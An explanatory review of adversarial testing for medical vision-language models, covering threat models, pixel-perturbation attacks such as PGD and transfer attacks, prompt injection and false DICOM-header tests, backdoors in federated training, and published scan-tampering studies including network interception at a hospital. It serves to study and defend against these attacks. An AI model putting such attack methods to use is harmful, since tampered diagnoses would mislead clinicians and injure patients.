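# Adversarial robustness of medical vision-language models, and why some score below chance

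## How medical vision-language models work and what an adversarial test is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and returns either text or a score for how well the two match. Medical VLMs work on radiographs, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides, and photographs of the skin or retina. Two of their main tasks are drafting reports and answering written questions about medical images, known as medical visual question answering (medical VQA). An adversarial test measures how a model performs on inputs that someone has made or selected because they are likely to cause errors. The term covers several different procedures, and a bad score means something different in each.

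Regulators have begun to let related products into clinics. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared DeepHealth's software, which detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). It is reportedly one of the first such products derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). The FDA has also given software that drafts report text its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. Aidoc's drafting tool received the designation in June (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026), and Harrison.ai's rival tool received it in November, according to a company announcement (*Harrison.ai Receives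 FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

### Matching models and writing models

Contrastive models match images to text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, trained one on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical articles. BiomedCLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity s between every image and every caption. The loss for image i is

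$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where τ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when the image lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and a mirror-image term does the same for each caption.

A contrastive model cannot generate text. To classify a chest X-ray, the user supplies candidate sentences, such as "a chest X-ray with pneumonia" and "a normal chest X-ray", and chooses the one the model scores as the better match for the image. For visual question answering (VQA), Zhang and colleagues had to add a module that combines the image and text encodings and a classifier that picks an answer from a fixed list.

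Generative models produce free text. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, a connecting layer converts these into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) built an early medical example, *LLaVA-Med*, with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a single linear projection as the connecting layer. They first trained only the projection, on 600,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projection and the language model together on conversations about 60,000 images. GPT-4 wrote those conversations from captions and article text, without access to the images, so some of the answers may rest on details that the picture does not show.

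LLaVA-Med's image encoder stayed frozen throughout training. According to the review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), the encoder is a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose contrastive model, and developers can replace it with BiomedCLIP. Generative models often contain the image encoder of a contrastive model in this way.

Google's open model MedGemma follows the same plan. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google further trained SigLIP, a 400-million-parameter image encoder, on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs and joined it to the Gemma 3 language model. MedGemma 1.5 keeps that architecture and adds support for CT and MRI volumes and whole microscope slides (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). General models such as GPT and Gemini also take images and return text, but outsiders know less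 about their internals. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the image encoder of GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

### From stored file to written answer

Hospitals store chest X-rays in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Each file holds the pixel values and a header with details of the patient, the equipment and how the image should be displayed. The standard, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), allows 6 to 16 bits per pixel for digital X-rays. With 12 bits, a grey value can range from 0 to 4095, according to the documentation of the software library pydicom.

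Some of those pixels may form words. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) point out that X-ray equipment sometimes burns labels into the image, such as the patient's position or the time, and that nobody can recover the original image underneath. A clinic therefore cannot treat every radiograph with writing on it as suspect.

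To turn the stored numbers into a picture, software first has to rescale them into physical units, which matters for CT but changes nothing for digital X-rays. It then applies a window, the range of values shown from black to white, and finally flips the greys if the header marks the file as inverted. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a radiology reporting system, warns that skipping these steps raises no error message. If the last step is skipped, inverted files appear as photographic negatives.

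The next step reduces the image to 8 bits, or 256 grey levels. MedGemma's encoder was trained on only 256 intensity values per colour channel, and OpenAI's guide to image input lists PNG, JPEG, WEBP and GIF as accepted files but does not mention DICOM. If the window covers all 4,096 values of a 12-bit image, 16 neighbouring values merge into each grey level. If it covers only 1,024, four values merge into each level, and everything outside the window turns plain black or white.

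Developers convert images in different ways. *Zero-shot large vision-language model prompting for automated bone identification* (2026), a study of X-rays of excavated skeletons, took the window from each file's header. Johnson and colleagues rescaled each image's pixel values using its own lowest and highest values, adjusted the grey levels to raise contrast, and saved the result as a compressed JPEG. Anyone who tests on their collection of 377,110 chest X-rays starts with images that have already been converted. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), which describes a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, had access to nothing higher in fidelity than 8-bit images.

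MedGemma's software then resizes the image to 896 × 896 pixels and scales the pixel values to between −1 and 1. The encoder converts the image into 256 tokens, the units that a language model processes. This is equivalent to one token for each square of 56 × 56 pixels. On a radiograph that was originally 3,000 pixels tall, each square spans nearly 190 pixels of the original height.

The language model receives the image tokens together with the tokens of a question, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" (air between the lung and the chest wall). It computes a probability for every possible next token, outputs one, and repeats until the answer is complete. In a test, a script usually has to reduce the written answer to "yes" or "no" before anyone can score it.

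General models treat the same file differently. GPT-6 Astra divides an image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and by default keeps the original size, so a radiograph of 3,000 × 2,500 pixels needs 94 × 79 = 7,426 patches. At the coarser "high" setting, OpenAI's software shrinks the image to fit within 2,500 patches. Gemini 4 uses about 1,120 tokens per image by default and between 280 and 2,240 at other settings, according to Google's *Media resolution*. If a test report omits the setting, readers can't tell how much image detail reached the model. OpenAI warns that its models are not suitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans.

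Even without an attack, current models often fail to find what is in the image. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models control of a radiology viewer. When the models had to find an abnormality on a CT scan and outline it, their outcome scores ranged from 0 to 25%. When a simulated detector supplied the finding, their scores on the same task ranged from 69 to 100%. A model's score under attack therefore means little without its score on clean images.

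### Terms for attacks and scores

A perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, chosen to change the model's output. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, state the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)$$

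Here x is the image, δ the perturbation, f the model with weights θ, y the correct answer, and L the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss, typically using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss. For a generative model, the loss can be how improbable the correct answer is under the model.

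Papers usually give ε as a fraction such as 4/255, which means four grey levels in an 8-bit image when pixel values run from 0 to 1. MedGemma's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the same change becomes 8/255, and a tester who uses 4/255 runs the attack at half the intended strength.

The effect of a change also depends on whether it is made before or after conversion to 8 bits. In a 12-bit file with a full window, four grey levels correspond to 64 stored values. A change of four stored values would therefore shift only about one pixel in four after conversion, and by a single level. Most of an attack that works on the 8-bit image may be lost if somebody makes changes of the same numerical size to the hospital's original file.

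A white-box attack uses the model's weights, and a black-box attack does not. Published weights, like MedGemma's, make white-box attacks possible for anyone. Some attacks fall in between. For example, an attacker without the weights of LLaVA-Med's language model could still download the public CLIP encoder that LLaVA-Med uses, compute a perturbation on that encoder, and try it on the whole system.

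Two easily confused scores describe the outcome of an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test items that the model answers correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, and its denominator differs between studies. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean images, and an attack makes 60 of those 80 answers wrong while the other 20 questions stay wrong. Robust accuracy is then 20%. The attack success rate is 75% if only the 80 questions originally answered correctly are counted, 60% if the 60 flipped answers are divided by all 100 questions, and 80% if every wrong answer under attack counts as a success. The goal can also vary, and forcing one particular false diagnosis is harder than forcing any error.

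The chance baseline is the score that random guessing would get under the same scoring rule. It is 50% for single yes/no questions and 25% if a test gives credit only when both questions in a pair are answered correctly. If the correct answers in each pair are one "yes" and one "no", a model that always answers "yes" gets half of the single questions right but no pairs, so its paired score is far below chance even on unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues observed something close to this in Med-Flamingo, an early generative medical model that almost always gave the same answer regardless of the prompt or test image.

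A model that reads clean images well can score near zero under a pixel attack, because the attack searches for errors and can find them with a large enough budget. Comparing such a score with random guessing therefore reveals little about what the model can do.

### Four kinds of test

Researchers use "adversarial" for four kinds of tests: those with altered pixels, those with inserted or reworded text, those with paired questions or images, and those with naturally unusual or degraded images. Only the first two involve an attacker, someone who chooses the change to get a wrong answer.

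An adversarial test can alter an image's pixels. For example, a tester takes a chest X-ray on which the model correctly reports a pneumothorax and computes a change of at most four grey levels per pixel that makes "no" the model's more likely answer. The patient's anatomy and the question stay the same. Dong and colleagues stress that such changes can pass a manual check because the altered image looks like the original.

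Some adversarial tests insert or reword text, either alongside the scan or on the image itself, and can leave the scan's own pixels unchanged. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which the model follows planted instructions instead of its user's. A test can also use false information without any instructions. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives models pairs of CT series for quality control, some with defects, along with a summary of the DICOM header that falsely reports the pair as complete. The summary comes either in the same prompt as the image or in a second message after the model has given its verdict. The study counts the defects that a model caught from the image alone but lets through when given the summary. Another variant adds a warning before the summary that it may be wrong or corrupted. A software fault could produce the same false header, but the test measures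 what an attacker could gain by writing one.

Tests with **paired questions or images** use clean images and check whether the answer changes when it should. For example, the benchmark ProbMed follows a question about something in the image with one about something absent from it, while MediConfusion asks the same question about two images with different right answers. Most findings that medical VLMs do "worse than random" come from these tests and describe how models handle ordinary input.

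**Unusual or degraded images.** Some patients have organs on the opposite side from usual, and some scans are blurred or noisy. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers degradation caused by the equipment or the patient's movement. It simulates 40 kinds of distortion, including motion blur, metal streaks on CT and uneven staining of slides, at up to five levels of severity. On VQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, lost 36.1 points from a clean accuracy of 67.0%, while MedGemma lost 3.1. The paper also calls these distortions perturbations, but it sets their strength by how much they degrade the image, not by their effect on the model's answer. The results therefore measure robustness to ordinary image degradation, and a model that does well on this test may still fail on a much smaller change computed specifically to mislead it.

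## Deciding who could alter the input and how

An attack that works in a laboratory matters to a clinic only if somebody could carry it out there and would gain from it. Testers therefore need a threat model, a short written description of the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the model, and which parts of the input the attacker can change and within what limits.

### Writing a threat model

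In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Samuel Finlayson, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, suggests first asking whether the people who send data to a model have different incentives from the people who run it. In many settings they do not, and a tester can then concentrate on outsiders and ordinary errors.

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for a mole's removal only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. A dishonest dermatologist gains only if the classifier labels a harmless mole "malignant". The dermatologist takes the photograph and controls it until submission, but can't get into the insurer's computers. They may know which public model the insurer started from, but not the final weights, and each claim reveals only whether the insurer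 paid. The picture must still look like a mole on that patient, in case somebody audits the claim.

Given this description, most of the test design follows. The test should be a transfer attack on photographs of harmless moles that the classifier labels correctly, and the score is the share whose label changes to "malignant". A white-box attack would still be worth running as a worst case, but its result would overstate what this dermatologist could do.

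Attackers may also be limited in time or in the number of attempts they can make. An intruder in a hospital network may have only minutes between the scan and the diagnosis, so the attack has to run automatically. Someone using a paid service may be able to try thousands of versions of an image, or only a few before the provider notices.

### Who would want to alter an image

Most of the motives in the *Science* article involve money. Doctors in the United States already adjust their records to get claims past insurers' software. Some practise upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. The article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. Other adjustments involve no false statement. For patients with obesity, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome rather than the syndrome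 itself, because insurers were likely to reject the combination of obesity and metabolic syndrome. Finlayson and colleagues expected the same habits to spread to images as insurers began to ask for images as proof.

The potential gain is larger in drug trials. If a regulator accepted a model's reading of scans taken before and after treatment, a company could add a perturbation to the later scans to make the model report the improvement the company wanted. An insurer might also alter mildly abnormal retinal images to pay for fewer eye operations, a hypothetical case described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018).

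Some people might alter an input to help a patient. The *Science* article describes a hypothetical doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and words the record so that a risk-scoring algorithm will allow it. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that adversarial examples closely resemble the workarounds people use to fix an algorithm's mistakes, and that the article's recommendations might do more harm than good. Testers can count an attack as successful only when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. This excludes harmless cases, such as a dermatologist who photographs a real melanoma again until a mistaken classifier recognises it.

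Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, consider more violent and political motives. An attacker might give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis, hide a real tumour to kill someone, or alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. Finlayson thinks attacks meant to injure patients are not particularly likely, and points out that people have known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade but few seem motivated to do it.

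### The objection that there are easier ways to cheat

Someone who can already get into a hospital's systems does not need to compute a perturbation, because they could swap in another patient's scan or rewrite the report. AuntMinnie's *AI-cyberterrorism in radiology* describes the weaknesses that would allow image tampering, such as image archives left open to the web, as much more basic than the tampering itself.

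Finlayson accepted part of this objection. In 2019 Finlayson called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. But an insurer could catch a swapped scan by comparing it with the patient's earlier images, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, according to a 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues. A perturbation leaves those personal features in place. Finlayson also expects that many doctors who would refuse to send another patient's scan would be comfortable rotating a photograph or choosing the most favourable of several.

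The objection is therefore strong for intruders but weaker for people who submit images as part of their job. These people do not need to break in, and they must keep the image plausible because their names are on it.

### Where an image can change

**Before and during capture.** The person holding the camera chooses the angle, the lighting and which picture to keep. The 2018 paper also describes a hypothetical ophthalmologist who fixes a printed pattern to the camera lens so that an outside company's model reports disease in every photograph. No check on the file would reveal this, because the file is exactly what the camera recorded.

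With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether they could intercept its CT scans. They waited at night until cleaning staff opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, between the scanner's workstation and the network. Installation took 30 seconds, and they could control the device from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the images crossed the network without effective encryption. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The hospital's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

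Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Someone who controls the PACS server can reach every scan, while someone who controls a single radiologist's computer can reach only some. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues used a simple search to find 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. Scans also arrive on DVDs that patients or outside doctors bring.

An attacker who controlled the software that converts images for the model could change the model's copy and leave the radiologist's original intact. If the attacker added a perturbation after the software reduced the image to 8 bits, the perturbation would also avoid the rounding that weakens changes to the original file. A digital signature from the scanner would not protect the converted copy, because conversion produces a new file.

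When a model is offered as a commercial service, anyone with an account can send it an image and a question and read the answer. They don't see the weights, but they can prepare an attack using public models first. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Background Matters* before trying their attack on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Patients who upload their own images control both the picture and any accompanying text, which makes prompt injection possible. They may also have a financial motive. In one of Mirsky and colleagues' scenarios, a person buys disability insurance, fakes an accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan. Patients can also unknowingly submit an altered image, such as one they found online.

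### A dishonest partner in shared training

In federated learning, hospitals train a model together without exchanging patient data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own images and sends the updated weights to a central server, which combines them. The server never receives the images, so it can't check whether a hospital has tampered with them. Every hospital also receives a copy of the model, which gives a dishonest hospital the access needed for a white-box attack.

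In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) simulated five hospitals together training a classifier on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. Although the paper is about shared training, most of its experiments appear to alter images only when someone uses the finished model. One experiment corrupts the training by planting a backdoor, which teaches the model to give a wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular trigger.

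The results depended heavily on how the server combined the updates. With FedAvg, which takes a weighted average, accuracy on ordinary images of bowel tissue fell from 84.7% to 18.7%, and the attack succeeded on 99.9% of images with the trigger. A model that gave the same answer to every image could produce both figures, so the 99.9% is weak evidence that the trigger itself worked. The hospitals would also notice the drop as soon as they checked the model's accuracy.

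FedProx discourages each hospital's copy from drifting far from the shared model. Under attack, its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 76%, almost the same as without the attack, while the trigger worked on 51 to 56% of the images that contained it. This result is more worrying because a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. A test of federated training therefore has to report both accuracy on ordinary images and the success rate on triggered images.

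### Whether people notice altered images

Two older studies tested whether radiologists would catch tampering done with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. In both studies the fakes changed the visible anatomy, unlike a perturbation, which leaves the image looking the same.

CT-GAN adds lung cancer to chest CT scans or removes it. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the cube's centre, fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings, and pastes the cube back. Mirsky and colleagues gave 80 scans to three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and didn't tell them about any tampering. Thirty scans contained added cancers, 30 had had their cancers removed, and 20 were unaltered. The paper's table shows that the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans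 with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with removed ones. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans.

The researchers then explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to find the fakes among 20 new scans. According to the paper's introduction, added cancers still fooled them 60% of the time and removed cancers 87%. The results section gives 70% and 90%, which would fit if it counts a fourth reader, an AI screening model that misclassified every altered scan. Each figure comes from only five altered scans.

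Cruder tampering worked less well. Mirsky and colleagues used software to paste real tumours from other patients into healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used a similar method on mammograms from 1,284 women. Their GANs inserted cancerous tissue into healthy images and removed it from others. A diagnostic model that had classified 363 images correctly changed its answer on the altered versions of 251 (69.1%). Removing a cancer changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one changed it in 209 of 319.

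Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake, without making a diagnosis. In a set of 436 images, half of them altered, they individually spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Next they studied 100 examples, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them. On 440 new images, they spotted between 27% and 70% of the fakes. Two radiologists improved, two barely changed, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%.

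False alarms were also common. In an earlier set of 100 mammograms that were all genuine, three of the five readers labelled at least 40% as fake. Nearly every image in a clinic is genuine, so a false alarm rate that high would be unworkable. The test was also harder than clinical work in some ways, because the readers saw images at reduced resolution and had no patient history to compare them with.

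A 2026 study in *Radiology* tested X-rays that AI had generated from scratch. Neither radiologists nor multimodal language models could easily distinguish them from real ones, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. The news article *fake x rays fool doctors computers* (2026) reports that 41% of the 17 radiologists noticed AI-generated images unprompted, and that after a warning the group averaged 75% accuracy on a set that was half fake.

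Human review is a poor safeguard against realistic changes to anatomy. A more robust model would not help much either, since a model that reports a convincing fake tumour has read the image correctly. The hospital has to establish that the file is authentic. Both defences are more useful against perturbations. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may easily catch such an attack, because the model's answer no longer matches the image. This works only if someone reads the image independently of the model.

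### The record of real attacks

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks "have yet to be found" in health care. Later studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Fime and colleagues ran their own attacks on research models and describe no real case. The argument for testing therefore rests on attackers' motive and opportunity rather than on a documented attack on a clinical imaging model.

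There is better evidence that attackers have opportunities to tamper with scans. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images freely accessible without hacking tools. Someone who can download a scan can't necessarily replace it, but Mirsky and colleagues mention a McAfee researcher who viewed and modified scans through a web portal.

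The absence of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a hospital can't easily recognise an altered file without a trusted record of the original. DICOM allows digital signatures, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any archive use them.

### Matching the test to the access

The table gives a starting point for each kind of access. If the weights are public, a tester should add a white-box attack to any row that involves altered pixels.

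| Who has access | What they can change | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician or trial sponsor who supplies the image | Angle, crop, choice of image, pixels before submission, objects on the lens | Rotations and crops, keeping the worst result; a printed-pattern attack; a transfer attack towards the answer that pays |
| Intruder at the scanner, archive or viewing computer | The stored file and its header, before anyone reads the scan | Added and removed findings, to see whether file checks catch them; false header data; perturbations of the original file, passed through the full conversion |
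| Someone who controls the conversion software | The model's copy only | PGD on the converted image; a comparison of the model's copy with the archived original |
| User of an outside service | Image and question, with no view of the weights | A transfer attack, and repeated attempts up to the number the service would allow |
| Patient or member of the public who uploads an image | Image, writing on the image, accompanying text | Prompt injection in image and text; a transfer attack |
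| Partner hospital in federated learning | Its own training images, labels and weight updates | Training runs with one dishonest partner, reporting ordinary accuracy and trigger success together; PGD with the shared weights |
| Nobody | Nothing | Paired questions and images; unusual anatomy; degraded scans |

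## Measuring what small pixel changes do

A change of a few grey levels can reverse a model's answer while the scan looks the same to a radiologist. Random changes of that size almost never do this, so an attacker has to search for the harmful ones. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's loss changes as each pixel value increases. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to use the gradient in this search.

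### How projected gradient descent works

PGD takes its usual form from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which writes one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The original image x, the correct answer y, the weights θ and the loss L are as before, and xᵗ is the altered image after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL has one number for each pixel value. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, the step size α. S is the set of changes within the budget ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel value outside this budget back to the nearest permitted value.

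Suppose the budget is four grey levels and the step size is one. A pixel that starts at grey level 100 can reach 104 in four steps. If a fifth step takes it to 105, the projection returns it to 104. Some pixels change direction because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel value by the whole budget in a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a quick way to generate adversarial images. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019), for example, used 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget. A tester can also run the attack several times from different random starts, known as restarts,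 and keep the most harmful result for each image.

To get a specific false answer from a generative model, such as "no pneumothorax", a tester computes the loss for that answer and subtracts each step from the image instead of adding it, which makes the answer more likely.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a very simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. Suppose every weight has the same size m, but some are positive and others negative. If an attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change pushes the score the same way. The score then moves by

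$$\epsilon m n = 150{,}528\,\epsilon m$$

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel out. The average movement is zero, and the typical (root-mean-square) movement is

$$\epsilon m \sqrt{n} \approx 388\,\epsilon m$$

The aligned change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as the random one, although both change each pixel value by the same amount. With weights of 0.001 and a budget of 1/255, or one grey level, the aligned change moves the score by 0.59 and the random change moves it by about 0.0015. If the score has to fall by 0.3 before the diagnosis changes, the aligned change will easily change the diagnosis and the random one almost certainly won't.

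In this simple model, the ratio grows with image size. At MedGemma's input size of 896 × 896 pixels, it would be about 1,552.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation and found that networks are significantly less linear in the direction of an FGSM attack than in random directions. The linear model shows how tiny changes can add up, but we can't use it to predict what budget an attacker needs against a real network. Nonlinearity is also a reason to prefer PGD to FGSM, since a gradient computed at the original image becomes less accurate as the image changes.

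Random noise is an inefficient way to cause errors, so a model that withstands it may still fail under attack. Noise is more useful for checking the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, suggests trying at least 10,000 random noise patterns on each image and confirming that they succeed less often than the white-box attack.

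### Attacks with access to the weights

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, used PGD and other optimisation methods to attack MedGemma with full access to the model. Their 18 cases were all cancers confirmed by tissue examination, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. More than 80% of these white-box attacks succeeded.

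With so few cases, the true rate is uncertain. For instance, 15 successes in 18 attempts would be 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 95%. Three cases per image type are also too few to show whether MedGemma is weaker on CT than on skin photographs. Because every patient had cancer, the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could make MedGemma report cancer in a healthy person, as a dermatologist might want to do to bill for unnecessary surgery.

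An attacker who alters a stored scan usually can't know what question the radiologist will ask. A perturbation computed for "Is there a pneumothorax?" may fail when the question is "What abnormalities do you see?" *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to work across different prompts. It changes the image's frequency components, the coarse and fine patterns that make up a picture. While computing the perturbation, it also adjusts a piece of text to make the attack harder, which favours perturbations that succeed regardless of the wording.

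On three medical VLMs and four VQA datasets, SPARTA succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the baseline. The gain is modest, and the baseline result is arguably more important because it suggests that rewording the question gives little protection even against a less specialised attack. A tester can check this by computing a perturbation for one question and then asking several other questions about the same altered image.

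Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, found that models using both images and text withstood attacks better than models using only one of them. A likely reason is that text the attacker leaves unchanged can still contain useful information about the patient. A short question such as "Is there a fracture?" contains no such information, so this advantage may not extend to VQA.

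The remaining white-box study, *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (Budathoki and Dhakal, 2025), tested text-guided segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure that the user names. The study adapted one model, CLIPSeg, to medical images and attacked it with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD. It measured the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. On heart ultrasound, PGD reduced the score from 89.9% to 46.6% with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1) and to 15.2% with a budget of 0.1.

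The results for skin photographs are much less reliable. At a budget of 0.01, PGD reduced the Dice score only from 92.3% to 89.3%, while the single-step FGSM reduced it to 84.4%. PGD was also less effective at 0.03 than at 0.01 on both the skin photographs and the endoscopy images, although the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack with many steps beats a single-step attack and that a larger budget raises the success rate, and PGD failed both checks here.

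The result at the largest budget is another reason for doubt. PGD with a budget of 0.5 left a Dice score of 82.7% on skin photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which shows no lesion. The attack probably failed to find harmful changes that the budget allowed, so the high score is not evidence that the model is robust.

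### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who can't see the weights can estimate the gradient by sending the model many slightly different images. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (ICML 2026) did this using only the model's scores for how likely each possible next token is. In such attacks, the attacker adds many small patterns to the image, one at a time, and estimates the gradient from whether each one raises or lowers the correct answer's score. The study favoured smooth patterns, which leave fewer possibilities to search.

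The tests used multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MedXpertQA, with images that included radiology scans, pathology slides and electrocardiograms. The targets were MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and a general model, Qwen3-VL 4B. The attack changed more than 40% of the answers that were initially correct. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough to protect a model if its provider gives users these scores. Withholding the scores would force an attacker to make many more queries, but Carlini and colleagues describe methods that need only the model's final answer.

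On a difficult multiple-choice test, some of a model's initially correct answers are right by chance. Suppose a model reliably answers 20 out of 100 five-option questions correctly and picks at random on the other 80. It will get about 16 of those right, for a total of about 36 correct answers. An attack that changed only those 16 answers would have a success rate of 44% without affecting any of the 20 reliable ones. A tester can reduce this problem by shuffling the options several times and attacking only the questions that the model answers correctly each time.

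A transfer attack may need no queries, because the attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* examined when this works for older image classifiers in ophthalmology, radiology and pathology. Attacks could transfer far better, even between different architectures, when the substitute and the target had both been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. They transferred considerably worse when the two models had different medical training data. VLMs built on the same public image encoder may share weaknesses in the same way.

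Shiroshima and Takemoto used three public models, OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP, to build transfer attacks. The attacks succeeded 44% of the time against GPT-5, 37% against MedGemma, 17% against Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The rate against MedGemma is less than half the rate for white-box attacks on it, as one would expect when the attacker has less information.

A rate of 37% is impossible with 18 single attempts, because six successes would be 33% and seven would be 39%. All four rates would fit 54 attempts, perhaps 18 cases with each of the three substitutes. Repeated attempts on the same image are not independent, so 54 attempts would provide less evidence than 54 separate cases. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet is probably too large to be chance. But it could mean that GPT-5 processes images more like the three substitutes do, and another set of substitutes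 might change the order. The tested models date from 2025, and their rates don't apply to their successors.

In the largest of these medical transfer studies, Ghosh and colleagues introduced MedFocusLeak and tried it on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack leaves the diagnostically important part of the image unchanged and alters patches of the background. It uses four public CLIP models to make these patches resemble a false diagnosis and to shift attention away from the real abnormality. They tested it on 1,000 images from several types of scan and photograph, with a budget of 16/255.

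The main score comes from a language model judge, which compares the findings a VLM wrote for the clean image with those it wrote for the altered image and rates the change from 0 to 1. The judge doesn't check either set of findings against the correct diagnosis, so an attack could receive a high score even if the VLM was wrong about the clean image and right about the altered one.

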